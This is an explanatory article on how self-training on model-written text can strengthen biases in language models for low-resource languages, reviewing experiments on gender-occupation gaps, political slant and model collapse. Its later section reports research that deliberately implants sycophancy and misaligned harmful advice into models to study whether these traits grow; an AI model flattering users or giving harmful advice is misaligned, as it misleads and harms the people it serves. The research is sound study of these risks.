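# How language models for low-resource languages can amplify their own biases by training on text they generate

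## How language models come to be trained on text they wrote

A low-resource language, such as Odia, Hausa or Māori, has little digital text, labelled data or software tooling compared with languages such as English. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need enormous amounts of text. Where people have put too little online, developers increasingly have a model write the rest, sometimes the same model they are training. If that model makes every nurse a woman, uses an insulting name for a minority or answers in the capital's dialect, those faults enter its training text, and training on them may strengthen them. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much worse it is for low-resource languages.

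### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. To generate text, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

Pretraining uses by far the most text. Developers run the model over billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions with good answers. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) calls preference training the standard final stage. In this stage, people or another model judge which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers can train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce answers with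 high predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Low-resource languages have too little text for every stage of training. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat (2026), in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, count over 14 trillion English words in FineWeb, an open web collection, and 11.17 billion Hindi words in its multilingual companion, FineWeb2. That is less than one Hindi word per thousand English words, although Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, describe Hindi as the third most spoken language in the world. Hindi is still better supplied than languages such as Odia and Amharic, and Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, use it as their high-resource control alongside them. For fine-tuning, the Aya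 Dataset holds 204,000 prompts and answers that people wrote in 65 languages, but *BYOL* (2026), a project on adding languages to existing models, found only 688 of them in Chichewa. Money is also a constraint. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of model-written text for low-resource communities, applies that term to communities that cannot afford to train large models or collect data freely.

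Developers can gain only so much from reusing existing text. Manoj and colleagues cite research in which models got worse after about four passes over the same text. Developers can, however, generate new text cheaply.

### One round of self-training

A round of text generation starts with seed examples. In *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) gave a model ten real examples per category, such as ten Welsh requests to a voice assistant, and prompted it to write a hundred more. In some versions, the same model then removed the new examples it judged bad. With the best method for assistant requests, a classifier trained on the generated text scored 87.7 on average across eleven languages, compared with 92.8 for one trained on the same amount of human data. The gap was wider in Welsh, at 77.2 compared with 91.5.

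Anikina and colleagues stopped there, and the classifier was a different, smaller model, so its mistakes never reached the generator. In self-training, by contrast, developers train the generator itself on the text that passed the filter, and the updated model writes the next batch.

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran that full cycle with two open English-centred models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round the model generated a billion tokens, from either an empty prompt or the first few tokens of real text, and the team then continued pretraining it on the output. After three rounds from an empty prompt, the smaller model's average over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6. Filtering the text by how predictable it was to the model produced no gain. By contrast, training on a billion tokens from the developers' ordinary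 corpus raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's unchanged. The losses are small, but they appeared in every unfiltered setting. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the self-improvement others report comes from human-designed pipelines that bring in outside information.

Their set-up uses continued training, in which each round starts from the weights the previous round produced. In restarted training, developers start each round from the same early model, so only the generated text carries over. The results also depend heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours the most likely words, and on which outputs the developers keep.

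### Loops across languages

Translation researchers were using model-written text long before chatbots. In back-translation, which dates from 2016, a developer who wants better English-to-Odia translation takes Odia sentences that people wrote and has the model translate them into English, probably badly. The model is then trained to produce the original Odia from that English. Its mistakes appear only in the input, and every sentence it learns to write came from a person. In self-distillation, the human text is the input instead, and the model is trained to treat its own translation as the correct answer.

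Self-distillation can work. *CycleDistill* (2025) reports gains of 20 to 30 points on chrF, a measure of character overlap with reference translations, after one cycle in three Indian languages. But when Bathla and colleagues tried the method on a weaker model of 3 billion parameters, 99% of its outputs contained no Odia script after three cycles of training to translate into Odia, and most were in English. Its score on a close variant of chrF fell from 7.2 to about 0.5, whereas back-translation reached 19.4 with no human-translated pairs and 41.3 with a thousand. In Swahili, the self-distilled model stayed in the right language but scored below the untrained model on all eight measures. The most likely explanation is that a model has to write a language passably before its own output is worth training on.

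Other methods train on a reward instead of a fixed answer. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had models translate English into languages such as Wolof and back, and rewarded them for recovering the English. Translations improved in all six languages tested. But the reward depends only on the English, so a Wolof sentence in the wrong dialect could receive the full reward as long as the model can translate it back correctly.

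Agreement between languages can also serve as the reward. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) gave a model a thousand English maths questions without answers. The model translated each question and answered every version 32 times, and an answer earned a larger reward the larger its share of all the answers across languages. Average accuracy rose by 7.8, 15.1 and 21.7 points in models of increasing size, though the middle model's accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8 to 17.6. Agreement is a decent proxy for truth in arithmetic, where independent mistakes seldom give the same number, but a much worse one for stereotypes, because a model may produce the same stereotype in every language it handles.

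Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, applied a related idea to everyday cultural knowledge. Their model answered each question several times in English and several times in a local language. They then used Google Translate to turn the answer from the more consistent language into a training target for the other. Scores for questions in English rose from 53.6 to 58.9. Local-language scores barely moved on average, and they fell in Hausa (24.6 to 21.3), Assamese (16.6 to 13.4), Sundanese (28.6 to 25.1) and Amharic (4.2 to 1.7). Soegeng and colleagues attribute this to scarce data, noting that Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese made up less than 1% of the cultural training data.

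Preference training has its own version of the loop. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, began with a model that had already gone through DPO on English comparisons. Such a model contains a hidden reward. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ it is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

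where $\pi$ gives the probability of the answer under the tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probability under the model before tuning, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. An answer scores well if English preference training made it more probable. The team had the model write ten answers to, say, a Bengali prompt, scored each against the English version of the prompt, and used the best and worst as a training pair. Then they repeated the process with the updated model. Over two rounds its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge, went from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

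The method had the side effect of lengthening answers, because its reward favoured long ones. In the main experiment, on English and four other European languages, a single round made answers 46% longer on average. A length penalty cut the increase to 19%. Length is not a social bias, and there was no control trained on human text, but the result is directly relevant to bias because it shows a reward from inside the model strengthening a trait of its answers. An earlier paper, *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (2024), based its reward on the gap between a model's strong and weak languages. When Yang and colleagues ran that method for comparison, performance in most languages got worse in the second round.

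### Four sources of synthetic data

Researchers use "self-improvement" loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly enough to include teacher models and outside judges, provided the process runs without people. In *CroCo*, for instance, the model writes all the candidate answers, but a separate reward model ranks them. This broad definition is fine for engineering, but tracing a bias requires knowing which model wrote the text and which model then trained on it. Synthetic data, meaning any model-written training text, comes from four sources.

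Self-generated training data is text written by a model and then used to train that same model or its direct successor. Only this kind of training data creates a loop in the strict sense, where an error in one round can make the same error more likely in the next.

Much recent work on low-resource languages relies on a stronger teacher model instead. In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) built small models for 54 languages at under $50 each. A large teacher, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, wrote prompts and answers in each language and translated 15,000 rows of English instruction data. The developers then fine-tuned a much smaller student, IBM's Granite 4 Micro, on this data. Translation from English improved by 13.1 points on average on the same variant of chrF. The student already handled Telugu and Bengali fairly well, and it gained little or nothing in either. Its Telugu scores fell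 slightly on four of five benchmarks, and its Bengali translation got worse in both directions. The teacher never trains on the student's writing, so the student's errors don't feed back into the training data, but the student can still learn the teacher's faults. Devine and colleagues warn of foreign cultural norms and of "translationese", the stilted phrasing of translated text. They relied mainly on the teacher's tendency to refuse to keep out offensive content, and they say some may remain.

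Machine translation supplies the most model-written text. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, for a total of about 2.83 trillion tokens. Roughly two-fifths of the English sample was itself to come from questions and answers that a model had generated from web pages. For twelve of the languages, the same model translated the documents, graded the translations and rewrote the rejected ones. On a smaller scale, *BYOL* combines the 688 human-written Chichewa examples with 10,196 translated ones.

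Model-written web pages that developers collect by accident are harder to classify, because a crawl may pick up both a model's own earlier output and that of its competitors, in proportions nobody recorded. The amount of such text online is growing.

Real projects mix these sources. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) combines children's stories from a teacher model with translations, for 17 Indian languages. Manoj and colleagues at the Indian company Krutrim produced 540 billion tokens with several models, including the company's own Krutrim-2, and used another model to add translations of English text. They expect the variety of models to dilute any one model's biases. If Krutrim trains the successor to Krutrim-2 on this corpus, however, the part Krutrim-2 wrote becomes self-generated training data.

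### Bias, collapse and three kinds of error

Bias here means a systematic skew in a model's output. For example, a model is biased if it makes the doctor a man in 80 of 100 stories when the prompt doesn't specify the doctor's gender. A stereotype is a fixed idea of what members of a group are like or ought to do. Bengali pronouns do not mark gender, so a model translating them into English has to choose a pronoun. If it regularly picks "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse, it is following a stereotype.

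The term bias inheritance comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025). It means that a model trained on synthetic data picks up a bias from that data, whether or not the bias grows. If 80 of the 100 doctors in a set of synthetic stories are men, and a student model trained on those stories also makes 80 of 100 doctors men, the student has inherited the bias. Bias amplification means that the bias grows from one round of training to the next by more than it does in a control model trained on human text. For example, the number of men might rise from 80 to 85 and then 90 while the control stays at 80. Without the control, nobody can tell whether the model's own text caused the growth or whether any further training would have.

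Model collapse is the loss of quality and of rare patterns that occurs when models repeatedly train on model-written text. A regional proverb that appears once in a million sentences may be missing from the first generated batch, and after that the model has nothing to relearn it from. Collapse and bias amplification can occur separately. A model could lose half its proverbs without becoming more biased, or grow more biased while staying fluent.

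Three kinds of error matter most here: stereotypes, offensive terms and dialect mismatch. Stereotypes about gender and social roles are hard to catch one text at a time, because a single story about a male doctor is not wrong and the bias shows only across many stories. A word list will catch some slurs and other words that a community finds insulting, but a word can be harmless in one region and insulting in another. Dialect mismatch is text in a different variety from the one users requested or speak, often the prestige standard. For example, an Egyptian might ask for Egyptian Arabic and get the formal Arabic of news broadcasts. A filter that checks only whether a text is in Arabic would miss this, because the text is correct Arabic. Devine and colleagues treat Egyptian and Najdi Arabic as separate target languages.

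## The case that self-training strengthens bias

The text a model generates carries the model's existing biases. If the model trains on that text and nothing from outside corrects the biases, each round of training can start with a slightly more biased model than the last. Developers who check only fluency and benchmark scores may not notice.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studied how models amplify the biases of a dataset. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (NeurIPS 2024) compared the way models learn from model-written examples to the evolution of human culture. Most of the evidence comes from two more recent experiments, one on gender and occupation and the other on political slant. Both use small models and English text, and neither tests offensive terms or dialect mismatch, so for low-resource languages they are evidence only that a model's own text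 can strengthen a bias.

### A loop built from biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran the loop with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has only half a billion parameters, so retraining it many times took little compute. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 300,000 English professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. Some professions have about a thousand biographies and others more than 100,000, so the team cut all 28 to the size of the smallest. That left 27,752 biographies, or about two million tokens. The team did not balance the genders. In the test biographies, about 91% of the nurses are women and about 85% of the surgeons are men.

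The team first trained the model on the human biographies to produce the round 0 model. In each of the next five rounds, the latest model wrote a new set of biographies, and the team trained on that set and then discarded it.

They ran this loop in four versions, varying whether they continued or restarted training and how they prompted the model for biographies. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography and continued from there, writing about 52% of the average text. In few-shot generation, it saw three human-written biographies from one profession and wrote a whole new one.

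Seeded generation limits some of the ways bias can grow. An opening such as "She received her BS degree" fixes the person's gender before the model writes anything, so the proportion of women among the nurses can hardly change from round to round. The kind of career the model describes can still change. Proskurina and colleagues also compared four temperatures and found that low ones gave a narrow vocabulary and text that stuck closely to the human opening, while the highest gave text that strayed from it. They chose 0.9 as the best compromise between variety and likeness to human writing, so a careless choice of temperature is unlikely to explain any growth in bias.

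### The equal-opportunity gap

After each round, the team tested the model on about 19,600 human-written biographies that it had not trained on. For each one, the model had to choose between the person's real profession and a fixed alternative. The alternative was physician for a nurse, paralegal for an attorney, and teacher for a professor.

The equal-opportunity gap compares how often the model gets men and women right. For a profession $c$,

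$$\text{EO}_c = \text{TPR}_{c,\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{c,\text{women}},$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the percentage of people in that profession whom the model labels correctly. A gap of zero means that the model recognises men and women equally often. A negative gap means that it misses more of the men. To get one figure for all 28 professions, the team took the root mean square,

$$\text{EO gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\text{EO}_c^2}.$$

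Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling out. It also gives a few very large gaps a lot of influence.

In seeded continued training, the round 0 model had a gap of -8.75 points for nurses, so if it correctly labelled 90 of every 100 female nurses, it would correctly label about 81 of every 100 male nurses. After five rounds, the gap was -42.75 points. With the same accuracy for women, the model would correctly label only about 47 of every 100 male nurses and would label the other 53 as physicians, the only other possible answer. The gap narrowed to -7.01 in the first round, then widened in every later round, to -8.29, -15.64, -25.43 and finally -42.75, as expected if the bias reinforces itself.

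The model made the opposite error with attorneys, whose gap grew from 20.50 to 48.95 as it increasingly mistook female attorneys for paralegals. The gap for professors grew from 21.72 to 31.21, and the model more often labelled the women teachers. In all three cases, the model moved people towards the job stereotypically associated with their gender.

The test measures how the model reads biographies that people wrote. It doesn't measure how often the model would make a nurse a woman when asked to write a story, although the two behaviors probably have a common source.

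### Five rounds against a human-text control

Across all professions, the gap in seeded continued training rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Training on the human biographies had already raised it from 10.32 to 13.18 before any synthetic text came in, so the rise means little without a control. Proskurina and colleagues ran one by training the model repeatedly on the human biographies alone. Their numbering counts the initial human training as the control's first round, so its fifth round had as much training as the fourth round of the loop. Lined up that way, the overall gaps are:

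| Training | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, continued | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Few-shot, continued | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Seeded, restarted | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human text only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |

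The control ended at 12.57, slightly below where it began. All twenty figures from the synthetic rounds are above the highest figure in the control row. This is good evidence that synthetic text, rather than training itself, widened the gap. The control is imperfect because it repeats the same biographies, while the loop generates new ones each round. New human-written biographies in every round would have been a closer match, but there are too few for the rarest profession.

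The table is weaker evidence that the gap keeps growing with each round. Only seeded continued training ended well above its first synthetic round, and most of that rise came in round 4. In seeded restarted training, the gap jumped in the first round and then fluctuated around the same level. In few-shot restarted training, it rose slowly by another two or three points after the initial jump. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly protects the model, since the gap peaked at 18.34 in seeded restarted training and at 20.37 in seeded continued training. With few-shot generation, however, the restarted runs ended more than five points higher than the continued ones.

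Few-shot continued training fits poorly with a theory of steady amplification. The gap peaked at 18.82 in round 2 and then fell to 13.45, almost its starting point. By then the model's performance had deteriorated. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, ended at 24.63%, about what guessing among four options would score. Its accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80.05% to 71.66%. The gap between male and female attorneys shrank from 43.81 in round 2 to 0.20 in round 5, perhaps because the model could no longer tell attorneys from paralegals well enough to treat the two sexes differently. The nurse gap stayed near -29, so the model had not become fair.

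Chance also plays a larger part than a reader would guess from the overall figures. Proskurina and colleagues report one run of each version, with no error bars. In the first round, continued and restarted training should be almost the same, because there is no earlier synthetic round to continue from. Yet with seeded generation the overall gap was 15.84 in one and 17.51 in the other, and the nurse gap was -7.01 and -27.18. Part of the difference may come from the starting point of the restarted runs, which they describe once as the base model and once as the human-trained one. But the nurse gap also swung from -8.10 to -49.38 and back to -11.71 in later restarted rounds. The result for a single profession in a single round is therefore weak evidence, and this applies to the striking -42.75 too.

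In seeded continued training, the gap widened in 20 of the 28 professions between round 0 and round 5, but attorneys and nurses alone account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared gaps. Without them, the overall figure would still have risen, but much less, from about 13.0 to about 15.6.

Proskurina and colleagues interpret the pattern as existing associations growing stronger rather than as random noise. Nurses, attorneys and professors fit that interpretation, but several other professions don't. The gap for software engineers began at -5.04, meaning the model recognised the women slightly more often, and finished at 5.64. The gap for filmmakers went from -2.64 to -28.65 as the model came to miss men far more often than women, which no familiar stereotype predicts. For surgeons, a heavily male profession, the gap closed almost completely. Most likely, the loop strongly amplified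 some stereotypes and also added a good deal of noise, which root mean square counts as bias in either direction.

### Whether bias grows before quality falls

Proskurina and colleagues call their result "fairness collapse", an early stage of failure in which bias builds up before the usual signs of model collapse appear. If they are right, developers can't rely on ordinary quality checks to detect the bias. This is the most practical claim in the argument, and the one where the choice of measure matters most.

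The best support comes from the first round of seeded restarted training. The gap rose from 13.18 to 17.51 while MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 42.14% to 42.16%, so a developer looking at MMLU would have seen no reason to stop. Vocabulary variety would have been little help as a warning either. In seeded continued training, it stayed within a fairly narrow range for most professions while the gender gaps changed a lot.

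The order of events is less clear after that. In seeded continued training, the bias gap grew most in round 4, after a clear loss of quality. MMLU accuracy had fallen from 42.14% to 35.54% by round 3.

Over the five rounds, the loop's MMLU accuracy fell to 32.08%, but the control lost almost as much, ending at 34.57%. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from training a small model on nothing but biographies, whoever wrote them. After the same amount of training as the control, the loop scored 33.82%. Since the two models had nearly the same general ability at that stage, loss of ability can't explain why the loop had a gap of 20.37 and the control a gap of only 12.57.

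Proskurina and colleagues also point to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, as a sign of apparent health. Lower is better, and it fell from 16.07 to 10.55 over the same five rounds, which they describe as an improvement that hides the growing bias. However, they measured perplexity in each round on that round's own training text. As the model's writing becomes more uniform, it becomes easier to predict, so perplexity falls even if the model has learned nothing useful. The fall is therefore weak evidence of better quality on human text. Perplexity in the control also fell, to 12.01, because the model saw the same biographies repeatedly.

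Reading the output might have revealed some damage that the automatic scores didn't reflect. Proskurina and colleagues print successive versions of a dietitian's biography, and in the first round the model ended it with a web-page footer about the music site Last.fm. This single example doesn't show how common such errors were.

Their other bias measures give mixed support. The likelihood gap, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to biographies of women and of men in the same profession, went from -0.093 to -0.106 in seeded continued training. Proskurina and colleagues count this as further amplification, but the control reached -0.103, so most of the change would have happened without synthetic text.

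CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two nearly identical sentences. On the gender pairs, this share rose from 57.81% to 61.25% but ended at 55.63%, below its starting point. A third test, SoFA, measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement varies with the group it names. The SoFA bias score doubled, from 0.509 to 1.020. This would be stronger evidence if the score had stayed flat in a control, but the team reports no SoFA or CrowS-Pairs results for the human-text runs. The case for amplification in this experiment therefore depends on the equal-opportunity gap, the only measure that grew while its control stayed steady.

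### Political slant in GPT-2

A second experiment found that a quite different bias also grew. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on its own continuations of news articles, and report that it leaned further and further to the political right.

In a 2024 preprint, Wang, Wu and colleagues used 1,518 articles on US politics published between 2012 and 2018, with 506 each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles, then trained it for ten more rounds on its own text. To generate that text, they cut every article into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and joined the continuations into a synthetic collection as large as the original. A separate classifier, trained on articles with known sources, labelled each synthetic article left,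 centre or right. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.92 out of 1 on held-out human articles.

Before any fine-tuning, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's continuations as right-leaning, 47.9% as centrist and only about 5% as left-leaning. Fine-tuning on human-written articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5% when the model always picked its most likely next word, even though the articles were evenly split. The rounds of training on synthetic text then raised it further with all three text-generation methods the team tried. In a revised version from February 2025, Wang and colleagues report a rise from 53.7% to a peak of 67.6%.

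The shift is visible in the model's versions of an NBC News article about why Donald Trump found it hard to retreat on immigration. The first version, written after fine-tuning on human text alone, already replaced "undocumented" with "illegal" immigrants. By the fourth round, the criticism was gone and the model kept repeating the phrase "He is a man of action."

That example also shows the main weakness of the measurement. The fourth-round text is barely coherent, with whole sentences copied several times, and by the tenth round the model was mostly repeating "the president". The classifier was trained on ordinary journalism, yet it rated the fourth-round text as right-leaning with 99.5% confidence. When a model gets stuck on one phrase, the label for the whole article may depend on that phrase, so some of the measured drift could be a by-product of repetition.

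The 2024 preprint also tests six ways of running the loop, three for generating text and three for limiting the damage, without a comparison in which GPT-2 trains for ten more rounds on human articles alone. The first fine-tuning on human text had already moved the model to the right, so more training on human text might have moved it further. The results show bias growing over repeated self-training, but they can't separate the effect of the model's own text as cleanly as Proskurina and colleagues did.

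The GPT-2 results confirm that perplexity can improve while text becomes less coherent. In one of the team's printed examples, an automatic coherence rating from 0 to 3 fell from 2.58 for the model's first version to 1.24 for its tenth-round version. Perplexity also fell, from 6.68 to 4.23, which would usually be taken as a sign of better writing.

### When real data did and didn't help

The versions of *Bias Amplification* differ on whether human text stops the drift. Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. For overfitting, an idea from Taori and Hashimoto, they trained five times as long in each round, with fewer safeguards against memorising the text. For preservation, they kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round. For accumulation, they added each new synthetic training set to all the earlier ones, including the human articles.

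In the 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues concluded that preservation and accumulation prevented both collapse and amplification, and reduced the bias. In the published version, from December 2025, they concluded that amplification persists even when a remedy limits collapse. Holistic AI, where Wang works, states in its summary, *Bias Amplification*, that none of the three strategies stopped the bias from growing.

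The published conclusion should take precedence, and the February 2025 version, which has the same abstract, suggests how the same remedies could look so different. With 10% real articles in the mix, the right-leaning share fell, but Wang and colleagues' figure for bias towards the centre rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. A team tracking only the right-leaning share would call this a success, while a team tracking any departure from an even split would say that one skew had replaced another. Anyone who audits a single stereotype could miss a new skew in the same way.

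### A condition for amplification

Wang and colleagues also set out to say exactly when a bias will grow. Think of the model's weights as a point $\theta$ in a space with millions of dimensions, and suppose that one direction in that space, $u$, corresponds to the bias. The amount of bias $b_t$ at step $t$ is how far the weights extend in that direction. Training moves the weights a small distance, set by the learning rate $\eta$, against the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's prediction error $L$ rises fastest. Along the bias direction, then,

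$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \eta\, c_t, \qquad c_t = u^{\top}\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

If $c_t$ is negative, the step that reduces the error also increases the bias. Wang and colleagues call this bias projection. In the 2024 preprint, they also require that the training objective contain nothing that counteracts it.

Under this condition, training text can strengthen a bias without being biased itself. Suppose the weights behind GPT-2's right-leaning phrases also help it produce the short declarative sentences of news reports. Training on balanced news could then strengthen those weights, making the model's output more right-leaning as it learns the style. The rise in right-leaning output after fine-tuning on evenly split human articles is consistent with this explanation.

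The condition is of limited use for prediction, though. It comes close to restating that a bias grows when training pushes it upwards. It also assumes that a bias lies along a single direction, and somebody still has to run the experiment to find out whether a particular batch of generated text will make $c_t$ negative.

The team illustrated the idea with a simulation that doesn't involve language. The true data follow Beta(2,2), a bell-like distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5. An earlier, "biased" model has learned Beta(3,2), which has a mean of 0.6. In each round the team drew a large sample, gave more weight to values that were more likely under the current model, fitted a new curve and sampled from it. Over ten rounds the curve moved towards 0.6 and became narrower. Without the weights it stayed where it was.

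If the weight is just the probability density that the current model gives to each value, the first fit multiplies the true curve by the biased one, which gives Beta(4,3), with a mean of 0.571. Every later round multiplies the current curve by itself, which gives Beta(7,5) and then Beta(13,9), with means of 0.583 and 0.591. Each curve is narrower than the last, and its mean is closer to 0.6.

The simulation shows that a bias can grow without sampling error, which usually drives model collapse by leaving rare items out of a finite sample. But the growth comes entirely from the weights, which count likely values twice. It is an assumption that training a language model does something similar, and the simulation can't test it.

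### Separate neurons for bias and collapse

If bias and collapse are separate processes, they might involve different parts of the network. In their 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues looked for this in 66 versions of GPT-2, eleven from each of the six ways of running the loop. They tested whether changes in the weight of each of 9,216 neurons, the small computing units inside the model, correlated with changes in the right-leaning share or in text quality. After correcting for the number of tests, they reported 553 neurons whose weights tracked the bias and one whose weight tracked quality. When they looked at how strongly the neurons fired instead, the counts were 3,062 and two.

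The published version concludes that distinct sets of neurons are responsible for political slant and declining text quality, but the preprint's counts are weak evidence for this. They are based on correlations, and switching off the 553 neurons linked to slant to see whether it disappeared would have been a more direct test. The method also linked only one or two neurons to quality, and a set that small can hardly overlap with another. Since the quality of the text was plainly collapsing, whatever drove the collapse is probably spread too widely across the network for a neuron-by-neuron test to find.

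## The case that bias mostly holds steady or fades

A model that trains on its own text can also lose a trait, because it copies its earlier writing imperfectly and whatever it fails to copy is missing from the next batch. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that traits usually faded or stayed about the same. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. The team tested over a thousand models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, while Proskurina and colleagues had used a single design with half a billion parameters.

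### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues deliberately gave the models traits by fine-tuning them on a small seed set of model-written examples. A sycophantic model praised whatever the user planned, and a misaligned one gave harmful advice, such as investing an entire work bonus in one tech start-up. The other five traits were hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chip company NVIDIA, a superstitious optimism the team called "lucky", and a mystical, gushing tone it called "bliss".

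Each seeded model then wrote the training text for the next round. In supervised fine-tuning, it answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday dilemmas. In document fine-tuning, which is closer to pretraining, it wrote free-form documents from neutral openings. Both methods normally used restarted training. The supervised runs used Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 models, and the document runs used two Qwen3 and two Llama 3.2 models.

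To measure a trait, the team put twelve questions to the model and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score the answers from 1 to 100. If $s(M)$ is the average score of model $M$, a run counted as amplification when

$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,\bigl[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\bigr] \ge 15.$$

The score had to be 15 or more points above the seeded model's in at least one round from the fourth onwards. The team chose 15 so that the threshold would exceed the noise in the scoring.

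### Copies that hold or fade

Only 12 of the 270 document runs, or about 4%, met this definition. Five were for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. The NVIDIA runs are weaker evidence than the others because the team scored them for general caution instead of pessimism about NVIDIA, which it expected to be too narrow to survive many rounds.

The supervised runs were very sensitive to small changes. When Roe and colleagues implanted the lucky trait with 24 seed examples, it grew in runs with 30 or 40 generated answers per round. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by round six. If two extra seed examples have any effect, they should strengthen the trait, so the growth looks like an accident of those particular runs.

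More text per round made the traits steadier. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly level, and in a longer test it lasted 20 rounds without growing. In the document runs that the team highlights, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held or faded with 50. One would expect this if each model simply copies the text it is trained on, because a sample of 30 texts can easily contain more or less of a trait than the previous model usually produces, while a sample of a thousand is fairly accurate.

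Hopelessness and sycophancy fit this account less well. Some hopelessness runs reached scores of 83 to 99, although the original models scored below 5. Scores in some sycophancy runs stayed high until round six.

The team reran a selection of the supervised cases in which bias had grown, using new random seeds, the numbers that determine the randomness in generation and training. Bias grew again in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the same seeded model, but in only one rerun when the team also retrained that model.

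The second result is weaker evidence that growth is a fluke than it looks, because it mostly reflects how hard the traits were to implant. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples could take a model from just over 5 points to over 40. A retrained model often ended up without the trait, and then there was nothing to amplify. The 43 of 170 figure is more informative, but the traits differed sharply. Hopelessness grew in 36 of 60 reruns, while the other traits grew in only 7 of 110. For most traits, then, growth was usually luck, but for hopelessness it recurred more often than not once a model had the trait.

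### Preference training with carried-over weights

Preference training gave a very different result. Roe and colleagues used DPO, treating the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected. This simulates a company that keeps updating a chatbot whose users always prefer the newest version.

With continued training, the lucky and bliss traits grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs until the model expressed little else. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. With restarted training, the traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew only when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset, and even then they stopped growing after the second round.

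The training objective may explain why. DPO trains the model to increase $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $r$ is the hidden reward that Yang and colleagues used. An answer's reward rises as the model in training gives it a higher probability relative to a fixed reference model. If the preferred answers are slightly more superstitious than the rejected ones, the model can increase this difference by becoming more superstitious than either. The reference model normally limits how far the model can change. In the restarted runs the reference was always the initial model, but in the continued runs it was the previous round's model, so the limit moved along with the trait.

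Carrying the weights over between rounds wasn't enough on its own to cause amplification. The team found none when it ran continued document fine-tuning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the size it had used for DPO. Restarting each round didn't always prevent amplification either. In supervised fine-tuning, hopelessness grew with or without restarts. In reruns with the same seeded model, it grew in 20 of 30 restarted cases and 16 of 30 continued ones.

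In a LessWrong summary of *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, members of the team call the DPO growth "not too surprising", because the set-up rewards a model for moving away from where it began. No real users chose between the answers. The result still matters for low-resource languages, because Yang and colleagues' multilingual method also used a model's own answers as preference data over successive rounds, and it made those answers longer. Restarting would be the obvious defence, but the team members concede that developers are unlikely to do it, because they would lose the improvements from earlier rounds.

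### Loss of coherence as a brake

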